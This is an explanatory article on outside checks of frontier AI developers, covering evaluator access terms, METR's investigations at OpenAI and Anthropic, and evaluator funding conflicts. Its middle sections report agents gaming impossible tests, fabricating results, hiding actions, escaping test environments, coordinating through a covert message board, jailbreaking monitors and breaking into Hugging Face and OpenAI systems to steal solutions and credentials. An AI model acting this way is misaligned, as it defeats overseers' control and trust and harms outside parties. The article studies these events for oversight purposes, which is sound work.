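Apollo will get relevant code and data, records of the model's reasoning and rewards in training, and the ability to query checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and will list the questions it could not assess.

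Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so what OpenAI can ask to redact is much broader than Anthropic's list of categories. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

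The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because outsiders have no other way to learn about those models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a release. The committee could therefore still learn of a serious problem, but the public would have to trust it to act.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule has some merit, since an employee may be wrong about another team's project, and a company that formally confirms a statement has to answer for it later. But it gives OpenAI the most control over undocumented facts, which Apollo is least likely to be able to prove another way.

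### Is this the access Altman promised?

Altman had promised access like an employee's, but Transluce says its access "is not comparable". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same criticism of the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

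In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He thinks the programme plausibly meets the looser pledge on outside evaluation that six companies made in September, which OpenAI cited in its announcement without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

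OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

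Access to checkpoints and training records from unreleased models is a real improvement over a few days with a nearly finished model, but it still falls short of what Altman promised. The lack of an industry standard does not explain the gap, since Anthropic had agreed to broader terms with METR a month earlier. On the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2. OpenAI's assessors have some of the access that AAL-2 requires, but none has the job of examining the company as a whole.

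### Staff as witnesses

In the example of the million sessions, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would probably miss all ten attempts. An employee who remembers one of them can tell the auditor where to look, which makes staff unusually valuable to an evaluator. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* suggests that employee disclosures may be the public's only way to learn whether companies apply their voluntary safety standards.

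Employees also have a lot to lose by speaking. Transformer noted in December 2025 that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that they could forfeit large future payouts. OpenAI's channel for concerns ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to protect staff from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith. The law offers some protection too, but employees can't learn from either exactly how much confidential detail to share with an evaluator in the same office.

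The November terms could make such conversations riskier. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. To request an attestation, they must also tell OpenAI what they heard. When only a few people know about an incident, this information may be enough to identify the source. In October, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would let assessors talk to employees without involving the developer first.

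That same month OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. According to Zvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. A company has good reason to enforce such rules, because details that help an evaluator could also help a competitor or a thief. OpenAI could not protect those details if each employee decided alone what to pass on.

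The three researchers, by contrast, regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise, and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his final week at the company, and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised so much more. The three had just lost their jobs and may judge OpenAI harshly, but Transluce's account of its own terms supports their claim that the company has fallen short of Altman's promise.

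Zvi doesn't judge whether the dismissals were fair, which depends on what the three shared and what they had permission to share. He worries about the effect on other employees. Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, employees who are unsure what they may share now have a strong reason to say less to assessors. A clear written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would reduce that fear without exposing the company's secrets. Wider access to records would also reduce it, because an assessor who can use a tip to find the relevant log does not need to quote the person who gave it.

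## What have outside checkers found?

The result of an outside check depends on who does it, how long they have and what they can examine. The checks that developers have allowed since 2025 differ widely on all three. OpenAI and Anthropic began by testing each other's public models, and by November 2026 METR had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data.

### Rivals test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own alignment tests on each other's public models, and both published results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, acted to preserve themselves or helped people misuse them, and whether the models could undermine safety tests and human oversight. The tests used simulated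 settings, without some of the models' usual safeguards.

ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) reports that both companies' reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks. Conversational models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were more susceptible.

A developer may have trained its models in ways that suit its own tests, so a rival's tests are less likely to favour those models. A rival also has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. But each company knew that the other was writing about its models too, which may have encouraged politeness. Neither company examined how the other trained its models or decided to release them. The results also aged quickly. By the time OpenAI (2025) published its half, it had launched GPT-5, which it said was substantially better in areas like sycophancy,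 the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

### Agents inside four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without permission and pursue goals of their own, such as getting more computing power. The assessment covers the risk between 16 February and 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a lot of non-public information.

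80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) recounts that METR concluded agents at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal version of this. David Rein, whom METR placed inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses, found that agents had very broad permissions, that some cloud jobs ran outside the company's monitoring, and that a model could easily jailbreak the monitors. But he also found the models comically bad at key parts of the process, so they could not yet cause meaningful damage. That reassurance depended mostly on the models' incompetence, which was unlikely to last.

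METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from test environments or gave themselves extra permissions, and others made up results or tried to hide what they had done. The incidents show that such behaviour occurs at several companies, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it occurs, because the count depends on how many sessions people examined and what they noticed.

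METR stated that, apart from exceptions it marked in the report, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argued that assessing a whole company at regular intervals was a much more promising way to find risks from misalignment than assessing one model at its release. An incident already developing at OpenAI soon strengthened this argument.

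### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. It ran the agents in closed environments and meant each to work alone. But as Shivam explains in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, in May 2026, during training runs, agents started leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software. By late May they had also found a way onto the internet. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it in early July, but on 8 July the agents found another way to leave messages.

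One agent set up a message board, and more than 50 others found it within hours. Over the next several days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared tools and login details and divided large problems into smaller tasks. One agent became a coordinator and posted about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Records from a sample of 30 agents show that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. If the sample was random, the share among all the agents could be from about 15% to 50%.

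The agents were originally trying to pass the test. OpenAI researchers had accidentally given more than 1,000 of them impossible tasks, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The agents found a way to get a passing score anyway, but wrongly came to expect that the grading system would fail them for cheating. They looked for other ways to pass, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal solutions to the test.

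METR's investigation found that about 700 agents joined the attack on HuggingFace, including more than 90% of the 533 active on the board at the time. Zvi summarises the investigation in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). The agents obtained the files they targeted, and had mostly stopped by the time they lost access. They had also got into a computer cluster inside OpenAI and taken keys and credentials, which exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet.

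Nobody had assigned these agents to a team. Each set aside its own task to cooperate with the others, although most of the agents OpenAI was testing at the time never found the board. This behaviour is hard to discover by testing one agent at a time. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, between the first notes in May and OpenAI's disclosure in July, but an evaluation of a single model is not designed to find out what hundreds of agents are doing inside the company.

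The incident also shows that a risk assessment can quickly become outdated. METR's description of minimal rogue deployments covered a month that ended in mid-March. Less than four months later, a much larger group of agents, probably running on newer models, had attacked another company.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI allowed three outsiders to investigate: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They spent six days on site and published METR's 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

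OpenAI let the investigators read the agents' logs only in its offices and limited their scope to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. It invited them for two days, starting on 29 July, then asked them back twice to deal with unanswered questions. They worked until ten each night. According to The Indian Express, Cotra said that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned only on the last day about the complex way the agents had organised themselves. An investigation that ended after the first visit would probably have produced a different account, and it is hard to say what more time would have changed.

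OpenAI shared more than 1,000 extremely long transcripts, so the investigators had AI models similar to those involved in the incident do much of the reading. Wijk said that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The agents also used code words that confused it.

This weakness affects some findings more than others. The scale of the incident seems well established because it rests on counts of agents and messages. Explaining why agents joined the attack requires interpreting what they wrote, and a model often did this, tending to accept the agents' own explanations. The finding that many agents joined purely to help their peers is therefore less certain than the finding that about 700 joined.

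Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, objected that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened. He thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. OpenAI's own 38-page report covers the full two months, but in less depth. Zvi complained that it contained little reflection on OpenAI's decisions and safety culture. The outside team studied the agents, so the public still has to rely largely on OpenAI to explain how its staff handled the early signs.

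The day before the team first entered OpenAI's offices, METR proposed a more ambitious kind of investigation, in which outside experts could run the models involved and analyse their training data. Transcripts from one week can show what the agents did and how they explained it to one another, but they are weaker evidence about why OpenAI's training produced such agents.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. In one follow-up, published in October, an employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had reported similar findings in March after a three-week exercise at Anthropic.

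### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's longest investigation concerned how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. It thought Anthropic's survey of staff was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before it could do all of it.

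Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied that speed-up using Anthropic's own records. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, and figures for how much code people and AI agents were writing. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide range of topics agreed in advance, excluding particularly sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up met METR often, collected data and commented on the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide information it considered too sensitive.

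METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR also described this as Anthropic making about as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the two years before.

That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the index. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives some reasons for this wider range. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Automating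 more kinds of research could also raise the true figure above METR's estimate.

Someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could have missed the change. Zvi thinks they could reasonably have argued that there was one jump, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change in pace. METR could add the unreleased Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The newer models raised the figure from 1.7, in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, to 1.9.

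### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It credited about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. If the old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, and the rate without it would have been about 1.2. By this estimate, the added help from AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

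In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. Users of the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company as much. A twelvefold gain for individuals can be consistent with a doubling for the company. Suppose AI lets a team do half of a project 12 times as fast, while the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, or about 54%, so the team finishes only about 1.8 times as fast.

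People still direct most of the research. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them and rarely made contributions entirely on its own, although METR saw signs that this would change soon. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

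Zvi points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is one reason to take the result seriously. Investigators who already believe in an effect can easily read it into ambiguous data, and that seems less likely here. The team had some disagreements, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR still concluded that the rate had doubled.

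### The August report and Anthropic's threshold

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident in that rating because its best tests were no longer informative.

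METR read a private version of this report along with other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic has not published the private version, so readers cannot compare the two.

Anthropic's "not yet twice" and METR's "about twice" do not directly contradict each other, because Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR compared the pace in October with the company's own past. The August report also covered an earlier period, before Models 3 and 4 had finished training. By the rough calculation above, AI would have less than doubled the pace even in October, though METR considered its interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled it. The more serious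 disagreement is about what Anthropic should have concluded from the data it had in the summer.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR's evaluators thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework.

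In an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it might soon reach its threshold for sharply accelerated progress driven by AI, but had not found that any current model exceeded it. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company also admitted there that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again. In a further amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

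Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic accepted that it had met the threshold, though it had already been preparing its own analysis. Its wording did not concede that its models might have crossed an early-warning line in July. The timing matters because a safety framework can trigger safeguards on time only if the company notices when it reaches a threshold.

### What METR could not publish

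METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say whether they depended on redacted material, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms gave Anthropic more freedom to redact than its October agreement on embedded evaluators, which allows redactions only in narrow categories.

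Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work, but thought Anthropic was right to make them.

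The reason is good if the deleted passages describe methods that rivals could copy. But it also suits Anthropic commercially, and readers cannot tell how many of the deletions were necessary. There is less reason to suspect that Anthropic was hiding bad news about how fast its models are improving, since METR could publish its estimate of the speed. A company about to sell shares also may not mind investors hearing that its models are improving twice as fast.

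METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. This uncertainty makes the redactions a bigger problem. If the evidence clearly pointed one way, readers could more safely rely on METR to report it. Since it doesn't, other experts' interpretations would be especially useful, but those experts cannot see it. Zvi suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report, which would let legislators examine the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

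### Which claims held up?

METR reviewed both of Anthropic's conclusions about the risk from automated research and overturned neither. This is more reassuring about the models than about Anthropic's reasoning, because a company that rated every model "low risk" would be right until its models became capable of causing a catastrophe, and no one could tell from the ratings when that happened. METR's criticisms of the February survey and of the August account of acceleration are better evidence of how well Anthropic would notice such a change.

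The corrections have mostly made the companies' accounts less reassuring. Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, and the investigation at OpenAI found cooperation among hundreds of agents in what could have looked like a few models escaping from a test. The sample is small, and investigators look harder for hidden problems than for hidden good news. Still, readers of a developer's own risk assessment have some reason to assume that the truth is a little worse.

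Some claims require more trust from readers than others. Anyone with enough money can repeat tests on public models. Hugging Face could in principle use its own records to confirm part of what the agents did to its systems. To assess Anthropic's pace of research, outsiders can check the scores of its released models, and future releases will show whether its public models are also improving at something like METR's estimated rate. But outsiders cannot check the 80% credited to AI or the apparent absence of bottlenecks, which matter most for predicting whether progress will keep accelerating.

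These deeper checks also depend heavily on one organisation. METR led or took part in all of those done after the 2025 exchange, so a mistake in its methods could affect several findings at once. Scientists would normally have a second team repeat the work, but the public has only one outside account of the agents' logs at OpenAI and one of the research data at Anthropic. The people best placed to say whether METR read those records correctly work for the companies it was checking.

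## Who pays the checkers, and does it change what they report?

METR takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm that will also place evaluators inside the company. It is too early to compare the reports of AI evaluators who are paid by the companies they check with the reports of those who aren't, so the best evidence on whether payment changes what checkers report comes from a trial of pollution auditors in India.

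### Factory audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollution in the air and water. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an average audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in their sample. At the lower price, many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

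With the regulator's help, the researchers randomly moved about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

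The colleges also made surprise visits to some factories still under the old system. There, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 80% less common. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was a modest 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the new system. Most of this fall came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

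A simple inequality helps explain why the new system worked. Suppose an honest but unfavourable report lowers an auditor's chance of keeping a client by q, and the client is worth V in future business. An auditor who writes a kinder report has a chance c of getting caught, which would cost L. The kinder report pays when:

q × V > c × L

If a client is worth $10 million to an auditor, and an honest report lowers the chance of keeping that client by 30 percentage points, a lenient report is worth $3 million to the auditor. If getting caught would cost the auditor $20 million, an honest report is the more profitable choice only when the chance of getting caught is above 15%.

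In Gujarat, random assignment brought q close to zero, re-checks raised c, and accuracy pay raised L. Duflo and colleagues argue that these measures depended on one another. Without random assignment, auditors would still have gained from a reputation for leniency, even if their work was re-checked. They could also have taken a higher fee and kept inventing readings if no one re-checked their work. The researchers introduced the measures together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

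### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages and other loans into securities, then chose and paid the agencies that rated how safe the securities were. Many securities with top ratings lost most of their value in the crisis. These losses alone do not prove that payment biased the ratings, since the agencies also misjudged the housing market.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite are more informative. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged these loan-based securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have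 more business at stake. Neither study was a randomised trial, but both found the pattern the inequality predicts.

In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront. A bank could no longer withhold the fee because it disliked a rating, but it could still hire a different agency next time.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers also choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to avoid upsetting them. But unlike Gujarat's auditors, many evaluators work for nonprofits and took the job because they worry about AI, so they seem unlikely to invent results. Bias is more likely to affect which questions they pursue or how they word an uncertain conclusion, and this is harder to catch with a re-check than a false pollution reading.

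Re-checks are also harder to organise for AI developers than for factories. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models depends partly on evidence that Anthropic has not let other experts see. Random assignment needs a large pool of evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, while only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer.

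The regulator in Gujarat could also have a factory's electricity cut off, so accurate reports had consequences. Better incentives for AI evaluators might make their reports more honest, but developers might not behave more safely unless someone acts on those reports.

### Where the money comes from

Most AI evaluators are nonprofits, and nobody has settled how to fund them, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Accenture is the main commercial exception. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. When the companies announced this on 18 September 2026, Anthropic said it would pay for the work directly because it was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources" (AFP, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). No such source exists yet,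 as Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic describes this as building evaluation capacity, while Accenture describes it more broadly as investment in AI safety, so it should not be counted as a fee for checking Anthropic. Even if Anthropic invested $1 billion and all of it went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion annual revenue.

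Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a bigger worry. Under a December 2025 deal, the two companies run a joint business group and sell a product built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code. A damning report on Claude could cost Accenture sales to its own clients. Pooled funding for evaluation would not remove this conflict, because those sales are separate from the evaluation funding.

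The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a comparable conflict of interest when it audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that the firm ignored signs of fraud. Nobody has shown that Accenture has done anything similar, and its arrangement with Anthropic is only a few months old.

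METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, and on some government money, including funding from the UK's AI Security Institute and a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In September, Protos reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* that METR had announced $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months.

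The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) develops methods and standards for audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, its co-founder Brundage discloses that the institute accepts donations from non-executive employees of frontier developers, although no single donor provides most of its money.

Developers also pay in kind. Five of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have offered AVERI free use of their models, and METR relies on "significant free tokens" (free model usage) for its evaluations and research. An evaluator must run a model to test it, so free access for that purpose is fairly harmless. But METR also uses the tokens for its general research and engineering, which would become more expensive if developers stopped providing them.

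### The September letter

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". According to AFP, the letter's minimum conditions are that frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that the evaluator should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

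Accenture appears to fail the letter's condition on other business. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a different test, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably large enough to meet the requirement on dependence. METR has no comparable commercial business with Anthropic, but its daily work depends more on Anthropic because it needs access to the company's models and records. Large business partners can therefore meet Anthropic's test more easily than small nonprofits can, while the opposite is true of the letter's test.

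The letter does not rule out a flat fee from the company being examined. Such a fee does not formally depend on the findings, but the evaluator's next contract might. Similarly, when credit rating agencies were paid upfront, their future contracts could still depend on the ratings they gave. The condition is much stronger if "reward" includes the prospect of being hired again, but any evaluator chosen by a developer would then find it hard to meet.

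### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

David Sacks has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

The writer Kevin Bass made a more detailed accusation in a viral post, which Protos reported without checking. He claims that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR through the foundation Good Ventures and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has put the shares into a nonprofit. Forbes estimated the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which could have been worth over $7 billion at the company's valuation in May. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive says they did not go to his organisation. METR's public list of supporters, which is incomplete, names neither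 Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving.

METR's reply does not fully answer Sacks, because it covers AI companies and executives but not a foundation that owns Anthropic shares. But such a donation would bias a report only if METR believed the donor wanted to protect the value of its shares and acted on that belief. METR also has many donors, so it should depend less on any one of them. It could settle much of the argument by publishing how much each large donor gives and whether that donor holds shares in a developer.

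METR's findings cannot show whether its funding changes what it reports. METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence and said the company understated how much its research had sped up. But Bass thinks alarming stories about AI also raise the value of Anthropic's shares. If reassuring and alarming reports both count as signs of bias, no report could clear METR. A better test would be whether a team with different funders reached the same conclusions from the same records.

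### Dependence without payment

METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR approved the final text, so Anthropic could not change METR's conclusions without its consent. Anthropic could still influence the wording, which it could not have done in a fully independent review.

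Evaluators also have to consider whether the developer will give them access again. For an unpaid evaluator, V in the inequality is the value of that future access, which may matter more to researchers than a fee. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has some protection, since Anthropic would attract a lot of criticism if it expelled an evaluator it had publicly praised. But Anthropic could draw less attention by answering METR's questions slowly or offering it a narrower project next time.

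Some measures against leaks could make evaluators more dependent on the developers they check. Reuters reported in October that the companies and evaluators had discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An evaluator who could work with only one developer would have more to lose from a quarrel with it. The companies and evaluators had also discussed having the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work, which might discourage the evaluators from following up awkward leads.

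Checkers can also have personal ties to the companies they assess. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that people would generally consider an accountant conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Psychological research by Bazerman and colleagues, which Duflo and colleagues cite, suggests that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try.

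These ties are hard to avoid because few people outside the developers understand how frontier models are trained. An evaluator who used to work at a developer may know which records to ask for, but may also still own its shares. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees often cannot sell their equity for some time. They also worry about evaluators who later take jobs at the companies they assessed. An evaluator who hopes for such a job has a reason to assess the company leniently, whoever pays for the evaluation.

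### Which remedies would help?

The proposed remedies deal with different sources of pressure:

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A pooled levy on developers | No single developer can withhold money over a bad report | Developers may still control access, or the pool itself |
| Government funding | Evaluators do not need the industry's money | Officials may prefer reassuring reports or cut the budget |
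| Random assignment | Developers cannot shop for a lenient evaluator | Few evaluators are qualified, and more people see each company's secrets |
| Insurers as clients | The client loses money if a report is too kind | Insurers have little reason to care about losses above the policy limit |
| Cooling-off periods before joining a developer | Evaluators have less reason to seek a job through kindness | Friendships, past jobs and old shares remain |
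| Publishing the evidence | Other experts can check the conclusions | Secrets stay redacted |

A levy would be small compared with what developers raise. A 0.2% charge on the $65 billion funding round that Anthropic completed before its listing would have raised $130 million, close to a year of METR's new commitments at the recent rate. Anthropic has supported pooled or state funding since proposing it in a June policy framework, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. It could pay into a fund that others control without waiting for a law, but it would have to give up choosing who received the money.

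An inspector that also insures what it inspects loses money if it passes something dangerous. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected and insured steam boilers. It grew into TÜV, which now inspects products from cars to medical devices. Brundage wants insurers to consider audits when they set prices, and Fortune (2026) published an argument that the FRONTIER Act, a bill to create independent oversight of AI developers, would build a market for verification that eventually includes insurers.

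Relying on insurers to pay for checks works less well for catastrophes, because a policy caps what the insurer can lose. Suppose a policy pays out at most $1 billion, and there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster that causes $100 billion of damage. The insurer's expected loss is $1 million and society's is $100 million, so the insurer would pay for far less checking than society needs.

Brundage also suggests an AI version of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit set up after the Enron scandal to audit the auditors of American companies. The AI version could fine careless evaluators or withdraw their accreditation, which would raise two terms in the inequality, the chance of getting caught and the penalty. But it would do little about access, and it would need to hire some of the same scarce experts.

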